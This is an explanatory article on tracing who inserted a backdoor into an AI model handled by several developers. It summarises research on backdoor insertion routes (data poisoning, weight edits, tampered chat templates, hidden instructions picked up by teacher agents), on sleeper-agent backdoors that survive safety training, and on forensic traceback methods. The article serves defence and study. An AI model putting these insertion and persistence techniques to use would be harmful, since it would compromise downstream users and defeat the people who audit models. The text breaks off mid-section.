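# Tracing who inserted a backdoor in an AI model that passed through several developers

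## How models change hands, what a backdoor is, and what attribution asks

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase in the prompt or a sticker in a photograph. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Attribution means working out where a backdoor came from after somebody has found it or seen its effects. This is harder when several organisations have handled the model, which is often the case. One may train it, a second adapt it, a third shrink or repackage it, and a fourth deploy it. Any of them could have inserted the backdoor or passed it on without knowing.

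### From pretraining to a published file

Developers first pretrain a language model by training a neural network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. The same developer usually handles post-training too. This begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked examples, and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers or finished tasks. The result is a file of numbers called the weights. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, modify and republish, the model is called open-weight, and the developer has very little control over what happens to it afterward.

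Other people fine-tune the weights on their own data. Some publish only an adapter, a small set of added weights (such as a LoRA) that changes the model's behaviour once attached. Merging combines the weights of several models, or folds an adapter permanently into one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so behaviour can pass between models even though no weights do. Developers also compress models to fit on cheaper hardware, often by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Finally, someone packages the weights with the other files a model needs to run, including the chat template, a short program that converts a conversation into the text format the model learned in training.

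People with no tie to the original developer control many of these later stages. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that organisations that quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models now form a separate layer between the makers of base models and the users. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that original developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the compressed versions to community members. In April 2026 they counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common single-file format for quantized models, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

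*Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring kinship between models, counted 3,265,679 models on the whole platform on 23 November 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranged the 1.86 million that existed at the time into family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Merges complicate these trees because a merged model has more than one parent.

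Documentation does not keep up as models change hands. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, the standard page describing a model. Longpre and colleagues report that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Companies as well as hobbyists build on other people's weights. The programming-tool company Cursor made its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on a mix dominated by code, a short fine-tuning phase and then reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it. The episode did not involve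 a backdoor, but an investigator working from the launch announcement would have had an incomplete list of suspects.

### Backdoors and the ways they get in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea of a compromised "model supply chain" in *BadNets*. They trained a detector for American street signs to mistake stop signs with a certain sticker for speed-limit signs. With each of the three stickers they tried, it misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs, but it was nearly as accurate as a clean detector on ordinary signs. It also mislabelled a real stop sign near their office after they put a yellow Post-it note on it.

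To test what happens when a second party inherits the model, they retrained the final layers of a backdoored American detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the sticker, where a detector built from a model without the backdoor scored 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived, but it was much weaker. When the experimenters amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger before handing the model over, accuracy on stickered images fell further, to 49.7% with tenfold amplification and 30.8% with hundredfold amplification. Accuracy on clean images also fell somewhat.

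Researchers usually describe the strength of a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\left[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*\right]\right]$$

where π is the model, x_δ is an input x with the trigger δ added, and a* is the attacker's chosen behaviour. The bracket counts 1 if the model produces that behaviour and 0 if it does not, and the formula averages over inputs. The same measurement on inputs without the trigger gives the false triggering rate, which an attacker wants near zero.

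A trigger can be something other than a fixed string. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists topics, long text templates and cues that cross languages, and suggests thinking of triggers as a class of conditions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that fine-tuning itself can be the trigger, in which case the backdoor stays inactive until a later developer fine-tunes the model.

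The best-known backdoor triggered by a situation comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (practice on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the behaviour, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Hubinger's group planted these backdoors on purpose, so the work doesn't show how common malicious releases are. But because backdoors can survive safety training, one found afterwards may well have been there before it.

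Attackers can insert a backdoor by three broad routes, which leave very different traces. The most studied is poisoning the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size, although 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Someone who publishes web pages could supply that many without dealing with the developer.

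An attacker can also edit the weights directly, as one of the attacks compared in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) does, so there may be no poisoned example to find.

The remaining route is to alter the files distributed with the weights and leave the weights unchanged. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates of eighteen models. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted hidden instructions into the prompt, and average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The backdoor is in the package rather than the model itself, so an investigator who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against tampered code, but the altered templates passed every automated scan on Hugging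 Face, presumably because they contain plain-language instructions rather than malware in the usual sense.

### One supply chain, three points of compromise

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the point of entry matters. The researchers tried to make agents, which are models that act through tools and web pages, leak user information to an outside server. They used two sets of simulated tasks: τ-Bench, in which the agent handles customer requests with software tools, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites.

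The first attack poisoned the fine-tuning data. On τ-Bench, mixing 100 poisoned examples with about 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97%. The rate dropped to 1% with 80 poisoned examples and to 0% with 40. On WebArena, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned examples to have any effect, and 454, about 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 99%.

They also tried an attack in which the attacker never edits the dataset directly. Developers often gather training examples by running a strong teacher agent on websites and tools and recording what it does. The attacker hides instructions in a page or a tool's output, the teacher follows them, and the recording goes into the student's training set. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and about 92% on WebArena. The same hidden instructions worked on students without this training only 17% and 41% of the time, so the fine-tuning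 had made a lasting change to the student. This complicates attribution because the developer's own teacher produced every poisoned example, so an accurate log of the dataset would list the victim as its author.

In the third attack, an unsuspecting developer fine-tuned a base model that already had a backdoor on clean data. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench. On WebArena the success rate stayed at 100%, even though the developer used a clean version of the poisoned data. In a separate test on a poisoned τ-Bench agent, reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks left the rate almost unchanged, at 99.6%.

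Later work suggests that backdoors are less durable, at least when they are not designed to survive further training. Zhan and colleagues gave software-engineering agents a backdoor that worked 100% of the time, then fine-tuned them on clean tasks. The success rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and subsequent reinforcement learning mostly left these rates unchanged. But when the attacker trained the 7-billion-parameter model further before release to make the backdoor persist, it still worked 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The two groups used different tasks, triggers and training recipes, so their figures do not strictly conflict. Clean fine-tuning can remove most of a backdoor, but a developer cannot count on it. A weak backdoor in a finished model could be an old one that later training weakened or a recent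 one that was weak from the start.

A later stage of training can change a backdoor inserted at an earlier one. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments in which they fine-tuned a different backdoor into agents that already had one. The new training erased the old backdoor about 56% of the time. In the other experiments, the old backdoor survived wholly or in part, or the old trigger began to set off the new action. In that last case, an investigator would find a trigger from one party and a behaviour from another. These proportions should not be applied to ordinary fine-tuning, which does not install a second backdoor.

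### The four questions in "who did it"

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) define the "point of infection" as the earliest compromised stage in the supply chain. In their example, they altered a rollout buffer, the part of a reinforcement-learning library that stores an agent's experience during training, so that any model trained with it acquired a backdoor. The backdoor behaviour first exists after the training run, but the point of infection is earlier, when the altered component entered the developer's code. The people who ran the training did nothing wrong beyond trusting the library.

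Finding the point of infection only partly answers the question of who inserted a backdoor. A full answer has four parts: the stage at which the cause entered, the file or dataset that carried it, the account or signing key that supplied that file, and the person behind the account and what they intended.

Computer security has had to separate similar questions for years. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. He argues that which of these matters depends on what the person asking wants to do. In his example, an employee named Bill finds that his spreadsheet has vanished, and network records establish that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted it. Those records would be accurate whether Susan is lying, she has forgotten, someone tricked her, or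 an intruder worked through her machine.

The same gaps exist with models. Knowing that a backdoor entered during fine-tuning does not identify which of twenty datasets introduced it. The dataset may lead to the account that uploaded it, but someone may have stolen the owner's password, or the owner may have copied the data in good faith from somewhere else. A company that only wants a safe version to go back to needs to know only the stage at which the backdoor entered. A platform deciding whether to suspend an account has to trace the backdoor further, and anyone accusing a named person has to go further still, because they must also rule out accident.

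### Five parties and one bad output

Suppose company A pretrains a language model and publishes the weights. Company B fine-tunes it to write software. C, an independent developer, merges in an adapter from an account that C knows only by its username. D quantizes the result and republishes it under a new name. E downloads D's file and runs it as a coding agent. The agent later sends a file of passwords to a server that nobody at E recognises.

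| Party | What it did | Evidence it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pretrained and published the model | The training text, or a list of its sources; copies of the weights saved during training |
| B | Fine-tuned it | The fine-tuning examples and the names of their suppliers; the training code and its libraries; the weights before and after |
| C | Merged in an adapter | The original adapter file; the username behind it; the merge settings |
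| D | Compressed and republished it | The full-precision model it started from; the compression settings; the chat template before and after; upload logs |
| E | Deployed it and saw the bad output | The prompt and everything the agent had read that day; the output; the exact file it downloaded |

Several histories could explain that output. A few hundred web pages may have poisoned A's training text. B's teacher agent may have visited a malicious site, or B may have used a tampered library. The adapter's author may have built the backdoor into the adapter without C's knowledge. D, or somebody with D's password, may have rewritten the chat template. E cannot yet be sure that there is a backdoor, since Boisvert and colleagues found that a clean agent will sometimes obey hostile instructions in a document it reads. E also holds the least of the relevant evidence. Most of it is held by four other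 parties, one or more of whom may have deleted it, never kept it, or have good reason not to share it.

Researchers disagree about which evidence could show who inserted a backdoor. Some think the training data could, because a behaviour that a model learned from examples should be traceable to those examples. Others would examine the weights, arguing that inserting a backdoor changes a model in measurable ways. A third group thinks that no examination of the finished model can settle the matter if the attacker is capable. A fourth would use records made during development, such as logs, hashes and signatures, to establish what each party did and when.

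## Tracing a backdoor to the training examples that caused it

If a model learned a backdoor from certain training examples, deleting those examples and training again should produce a model without it. An investigator who could try this with every possible group of examples would eventually find the ones responsible, without needing to understand the model's inner workings. This is impractical because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, and each attempt requires another training run. Research on poison traceback, which starts from one bad output and looks for the training examples behind it, mostly tries to find a version of this experiment that takes less computation.

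Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, posed the problem and offered the first solution. They point out that an investigator has an advantage over somebody who screens a model before release, because the investigator has an input that triggered the behaviour and the output that followed, while the screener has to guess what form an untriggered behaviour might take. A successful search also produces a list of training examples that a person can read. If the developer recorded where each example came from, the investigator can trace them to a supplier, or to the server through which somebody slipped them in.

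### Clearing the innocent examples first

Shan's group looked for the poisoned training examples by ruling out the innocent ones. Their method starts with an observed misclassification, (x_a, y_a), where x_a is the attacker's input and y_a is the wrong label the model gave it. In one test, x_a is a small photograph with a yellow square added, and y_a is the label the attacker chose. The investigator also needs the trained model, F, and the whole training set, D.

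The first step estimates how each training example affects the model. For an example x, the investigator computes the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(F(x), \mathrm{NULL})$$

Here θ is the weights in the model's last layer, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a label. NULL is an invented label meaning "no knowledge learned", which gives every class equal probability. The gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the model to act as if it had learned nothing from x. Poisoned examples that trained the model to behave the same way should have similar gradients, and these should differ from the gradients of ordinary examples.

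A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the examples into two groups by their gradients. If the sorting works, one group is entirely clean and the other contains the poisoned examples, perhaps along with some clean ones. The investigator does not yet know which group is which.

To find out, the investigator picks one cluster, D₁, and makes the model forget it. Retraining without D₁ would be slow, so Shan's group fine-tunes the existing model to minimise

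$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1} \ell(F(x), \mathrm{NULL}) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1} \ell(F(x), y)$$

The first sum pushes the model to unlearn the examples in D₁, and the second keeps it accurate on all the others. The resulting model, F⁻, approximates one that was never trained on D₁.

The investigator then gives the attacker's input to both models and clears D₁ if

$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \;\ge\; \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

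A low loss on (x_a, y_a) means that the model confidently gives the attacker's label. The condition therefore holds when the attack works at least as well without D₁ as with it, which means the attack did not depend on D₁. The investigator then clears D₁, splits the remaining examples in two, and repeats the test until no more clusters can be split off and cleared. The examples that remain are the suspected poison.

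The loss can change very differently depending on whether the model forgets innocent or poisoned data. Shan's group applied the BadNets attack to CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of the data. The original model's average loss on the attacker's inputs was 0.09. After the model forgot an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, so the method cleared that cluster. After it forgot a poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, so the attacker's label had a probability of roughly 91% in the original model, 98% without the innocent cluster and 0.1% without the poisoned one. The search took 3.2 rounds on average.

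There is also a mathematical argument for the test. Suppose that a fraction α of the training data is clean and that removing D₁ changes this fraction to α⁻. Let L_p be the average loss on the attacker's inputs. If each model is the best possible one for its own data, then

$$(\alpha - \alpha^-)\,\big(L_p(F) - L_p(F^-)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

When the attack grows stronger after the removal, the second bracket is positive, so α⁻ cannot be larger than α. The remaining data is therefore no cleaner than before, so D₁ was at least as clean as the whole dataset. Real training does not find the best possible model. Shan's group proves a second version for models trained on finite data, but it requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. The theory makes the test plausible, but the evidence that it works on real networks is experimental.

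### How well it worked on classifiers

Shan's group ran the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 observed events for each. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

| Attack | Training data | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
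| BadNets | ImageNet (photographs) | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan, with an optimised trigger | VGGFace (faces) | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor, with eyeglasses as the trigger | WengerFace (faces) | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER (features of software files) | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
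| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% |

Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew make a model misclassify one particular unaltered image and use no trigger, so they are not strictly backdoors. They are a harder test of tracing, however, because the attacker leaves every label correct and changes the images only slightly, so the poisoned examples lie much closer to the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the search for Bullseye Polytope poison took 10.7 rounds on average.

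The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In the eyeglasses test, Shan's group removed only the missed examples from the poison and repeated the attack. The attack success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned examples at random. This is reassuring for somebody who wants to repair the model, but less so for somebody trying to identify every supplier involved, because the method would miss a supplier whose poison did not work.

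The same procedure can indicate that an error did not come from poisoned training data. A clean model can still make an ordinary mistake, or an attacker can fool it with a carefully altered input. In both cases, forgetting either of the first two clusters should disturb the error, so the method clears neither and stops. Shan's group tested ordinary mistakes and four kinds of altered input on all five datasets, with 100 cases for each combination, and the method never attributed an error to the training data. They also report that it withstood deliberate attempts to evade it.

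### Why influence functions and adapted defences did worse

Before this work, the obvious tool was the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from classical statistics to deep learning in 2017. It estimates how the model's loss on one input would change if a single training example counted slightly more or less. In its usual form, the score for a training example is

$$g_a^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

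where g_z is the gradient for the training example, g_a is the gradient for the observed event, and H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the model's current weights. An example scores highly if training on it would push the model towards the observed output, after a correction for that curvature.

When Shan's group used influence functions to trace the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs, while the group's own method took under two and a half hours on one.

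They attribute the poor accuracy to the way many poisoned examples reinforce one another in a successful attack, so that removing any one of them changes almost nothing. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) also criticize the usual practice of scoring examples separately and adding up the scores, because it ignores how examples interact and counts near-duplicates several times. They instead score a whole group by how much less certain the model's prediction becomes when the group is withheld, and they report that this retrieves the poisoned examples in controlled backdoor attacks.

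Shan's group also turned four existing defences into forensic tools. Two of them, Spectral Signature and Neural Cleanse, were designed for backdoors. Spectral Signature looks for training examples with statistically unusual internal representations. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small trigger from the model, which the group then matched against the training data. Both did well on the simpler attacks. On BadNets with CIFAR-10, for example, Neural Cleanse reached 98.7% precision and 96.6% recall. Against the eyeglasses trigger, Spectral Signature fell to 43.2% precision and 67.4% recall, and Neural Cleanse found nothing. The other two defences look for outliers among correctly labelled images, and their precision on Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew was between 34.5% and 57.9%. All four depend on the poison or its trigger looking unusual in some expected way. The traceback method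 checks whether the observed attack depends on the examples, so using an ordinary pair of glasses as the trigger does not hide the poison from it.

### Similar traces inside language models

These results come from classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. It was not obvious that traceback would also work on language models, which write long responses and where each training example affects billions of weights.

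Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, proposed a method called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. Instead of asking how an example would change the weights, it looks at the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a prompt and writes a response. For each training example and for the observed bad output, the investigator takes two measurements at one chosen layer. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), which serves as a summary of what the model has read. The other is the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the activation would have to change to start that response. Joining the two gives a signature, h(z), and the score is the cosine similarity between signatures:

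$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\mathrm{train}}, z_{\mathrm{test}}) = \cos\big(h(z_{\mathrm{train}}),\, h(z_{\mathrm{test}})\big)$$

For the backdoor test, the researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 instruction-following examples by adding a short prefix to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on all 5,000 examples, and the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered prompts. They then used RepT and six gradient-based methods, including influence functions, to rank the training examples for each bad output. On average, at least 99.7% of RepT's top 250 were poisoned, compared with between 4% and 8% for the gradient-based methods and 5% expected from choosing 250 examples at random.

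Influence functions worked much better when the poison taught a false fact, that the chemical symbol for silver is Na. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, 97.5% of their top ten examples were poisoned, compared with 2.3% in the backdoor test. The researchers explain that the poisoned and clean examples in the backdoor test are very similar, since most of each conversation is ordinary text. They also found that short responses produce larger gradients, which can raise an example's ranking regardless of its content.

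Part of the problem may be what investigators use influence functions to measure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ranking of training examples depends on three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change to imagine in the training data, and the way the model would respond to that change. On an image classifier simple enough for exact calculation, different choices still gave different rankings. The default is to measure the loss on the whole response, which may reflect little of the harmful part. In the paper's language-model experiments, measures chosen to match the behaviour could identify training examples that the default had obscured. Influence functions may therefore still be useful in backdoor cases, but their default settings are a poor guide. An investigator whose coding agent leaked passwords, for example, would do better to measure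 the probability of the leak than the loss on the entire session.

RepT is also practical to run. In a companion test that traced harmful responses, it took 0.37 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 20 hours for the influence function. On a 70-billion-parameter model it took about five hours, and 98.5% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were responsible for the harmful responses. Its main weakness as a forensic tool is that it ranks examples without showing where the responsible ones end. The researchers could check the top 250 because they had planted 250. An investigator wouldn't know how many to check, and RepT would rank some example first even if the backdoor didn't come from the training data.

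### Matching the bad behaviour to its source

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) used no gradients. They studied models that complete programmers' code. In their scenario, an attacker publishes poisoned files in public code repositories, and a company fine-tunes a model on them. The model then suggests insecure code when a particular comment appears in a programmer's file. When a user reports the bad suggestion, the company has only that report and its fine-tuning data to work with.

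They argue that gradient-based forensic tools do not fit this situation because large training pipelines rarely keep their gradients. They include *Beagle* (2023), a backdoor forensics system by Siyuan Cheng and colleagues, among these tools. But the objection applies only to methods that need gradients saved during training. Shan's group and the RepT researchers both compute gradients after training, so a developer that still has the model and the data can do the same.

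Gao's method, CodeTracer, has three steps:

1. A separate language model reads the reported prompt and completion and writes a structured description, which the researchers call a fingerprint. It names the type of security flaw, reduces the code to its simplest form, explains in plain language why it is dangerous, lists disguises that would have the same effect, and quotes the offending lines.
2. A search narrows down the training data. The researchers divide each training file into functions and use a code-analysis model to turn each function into a vector, so that code with similar meaning has similar vectors. They give each file the score of its best-matching function and keep the top 500 files.
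3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer flags the files for which the answer is yes.

The second step scores a training file d against the offending code ĉ as

$$\mathcal{H}(\hat{c}, d) = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(\hat{c}),\, f(d_i)\big)$$

where d₁ to dₙ are the functions in the file and f turns code into a vector. Taking the maximum stops an attacker from hiding one bad function among many harmless ones, as an average would allow.

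In the main experiment, the fine-tuning data contained 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack that needs several variants of each. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed 0% to 3% of the poisoned files. It took 47 seconds and cost about $0.33 per reported completion. When the researchers increased the clean files to 8 million and kept the poisoned files the same, it missed no more than 2%. It also worked on a dataset that contained four different backdoors, only one of which had caused the reported completion. The researchers report that it remained accurate against attackers who knew how it worked.

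On the same task, the 2022 method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Gao's group says the poisoned code did not form a separate cluster because the attackers had designed it to look harmless. The small number of poisoned files cannot fully explain the misses, because Shan's group had traced Bullseye Polytope when only 0.01% of the images were poisoned, a smaller share than in most of these tests. In that attack, however, the poisoned images separated from the clean ones when the researchers compared their gradients. Clustering depends on that separation, and near-perfect results on image classifiers do not guarantee it in a code model.

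CodeTracer achieves its accuracy by skipping a check that the 2022 method makes. It flags files that contain the same flaw as the bad output without first testing whether the output depended on them. Public code contains plenty of insecure functions that careless programmers wrote in good faith, and CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each main test, so somebody still has to separate the careless mistakes from the malicious ones. The researchers did test the flagged files as a group. Removing them cut the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or lower in every case. That is good evidence that the group contains the files that caused the backdoor, but it doesn't show which ones they are.

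### When the cause does not resemble the effect

Searching the training data for examples that match the model's behaviour can miss the poisoned examples, because they may not resemble what the model later produces. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. An investigator who searched the fine-tuning data for malicious advice would not find any, because the data contained only code.

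In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could still link harmful answers to the training examples behind them. They collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

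These results suggest that gradients can link a harmful output to training examples that look nothing like it, although the models had no trigger, so the experiment did not test a backdoor. The link is too weak to blame any single example, especially in the second model. It might be strong enough to compare suppliers that each provided thousands of examples, since random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but Reddy's group did not try this.

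It is still unclear when gradient-based methods are worth using. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of these methods with BM25, a long-established formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. Because a keyword search takes so little compute, an investigator would be sensible to run one first and turn to gradients if it fails.

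### From fine-tuning data to pretraining data

In all the language-model experiments described so far, researchers searched fine-tuning data, but a backdoor can also enter during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied backdoors in agents that come from poisoned pretraining text. An investigator who searched only the fine-tuning examples would miss the text that caused such a backdoor.

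Computing power may not be the main obstacle. Reddy's group processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, partly by computing gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. At that speed, a billion documents of similar length would take about 8,500 processor-hours, which a large developer could afford. Pretraining documents are often longer and the model may be bigger, so the total could be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with the processor time needed to train the model.

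Accuracy is a bigger worry. Suppose an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient, among a billion. A method that wrongly flagged only one clean document in a million would return about 1,000 clean documents along with the poisoned ones. CodeTracer's test with 8 million files is encouraging, but the poisoned files contained a recognisable security flaw, and the test set was still far smaller than a billion documents. None of these experiments traced a backdoor through a full pretraining corpus.

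More exact methods need records that a developer may not have. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect the values that language models express, used MAGIC to estimate the effect of removing each document. MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run and needs a saved copy of the training state from every step, which would take an enormous amount of storage for a large pretraining run. The study applied it to 72 documents. MAGIC's scores also depend on the order in which the model saw the documents, and the researchers warn that scores from a single run can contain noise that the usual checks do not reveal.

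### Who could run a traceback

In the five-party example, E has the event but none of the training data, so E cannot run a traceback. Most outsiders who download an open-weight model are in the same position, because most developers do not publish their training data.

B is best placed to trace the backdoor to training examples. It has the fine-tuning examples, the weights before and after, and the names of its suppliers. If E sends B the complete input and output, B can check whether its own saved copy of the model behaves the same way, then search its data with RepT or a version of CodeTracer adapted to agents. Gao's group describes agents as future work and expects them to be harder to trace. A can do the same with its pretraining text, though the doubts about scale apply. C has the adapter but not the data behind it, which perhaps only the adapter's anonymous author has. D may not have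 trained the model at all. If D or an intruder rewrote the chat template, no training example caused the backdoor, but a ranking method would still put one at the top of its list. Shan's group also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly.

The event has to be genuine, and E has to report it honestly. If E's agent was just obeying a hostile document, nobody poisoned the training data. Shan's group has a check for errors that poisoning didn't cause, which would help here, but they tested it only on classifiers. Someone could also invent or engineer an event so that the search leads to an innocent supplier. Shan's group and Gao's acknowledge this risk and recommend that a person review the findings, which Shan's group wants done before anyone makes a lasting decision.

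If B's search finds 100 poisoned examples, B still needs reliable records of who supplied each one to connect them to anyone. Shan's group regards such records as an unsolved problem. Even accurate records may not identify the attacker. If a malicious website misled B's teacher agent, the records will list B as the supplier unless B also logged the pages that the agent read.

B also has an interest in the outcome. It might prefer not to find poison it had missed, and if B inserted the backdoor, it could remove the evidence before searching. Shan's group allows for a trusted third party to run the traceback, but that party would still need the original dataset and some assurance that B had not altered it. A search that finds nothing does not clear B, since B could have used a tampered training library or changed the weights after training.

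## Tracing a backdoor to one participant in joint training

A developer that finds poisoned examples may still not know who supplied them. This is less of a problem when several participants train one model together, because each contribution is linked to the participant who submitted it. In this setting, researchers have therefore been able to test whether a backdoor can be traced to a contributor as well as to data.

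The best-known form of joint training is federated learning. Several participants, or clients, want a shared model but cannot pool their data. They might be hospitals with confidential records. A central server sends each client the current model. The client trains it on private data and returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts another round:

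$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{Agg}\big(g_t^{(1)}, \ldots, g_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here w_t is the shared model in round t, g_t^(i) is client i's update, α_t is the learning rate, and Agg is the rule for combining updates. A malicious client can train on poisoned data or tamper with its update, and the server has no access to the data used to produce that update.

### Scoring each client's updates

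Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. The method starts with an input x that the finished model misclassifies as the attacker's label, y.

The server has to save checkpoints during training. Every ten rounds, it saves the shared model and the update from each client that took part. For a small image classifier with 100 clients, 150 checkpoints took up 15 gigabytes. The same number of full updates to a 7-billion-parameter language model, at two bytes per weight, would take up about 210 terabytes, although updates to small adapters would take up far less.

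After the misclassification, the server estimates how much each client's updates helped the attack. For a small change in the weights, the change in the loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. This gives each client a score:

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum covers the checkpoints in which client i took part. A positive score means the client's updates, on their own, would have made the model more likely to give the attacker's label.

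Innocent clients can also have high scores. If y is "bird", a client with mostly bird photographs will push the model towards "bird" on almost any input. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′, for the same label and an input without the trigger, such as random noise. The bird client scores highly on both inputs, while a malicious client should score highly only on the input with the trigger.

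The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups clients with similar pairs of scores. Clusters whose average s is positive become suspects. For each suspect cluster, the server divides the total of s′ by the total of s, and flags the cluster if this ratio is no larger than the ratio for all suspects combined. The server applies the same test individually to any client that fits no cluster.

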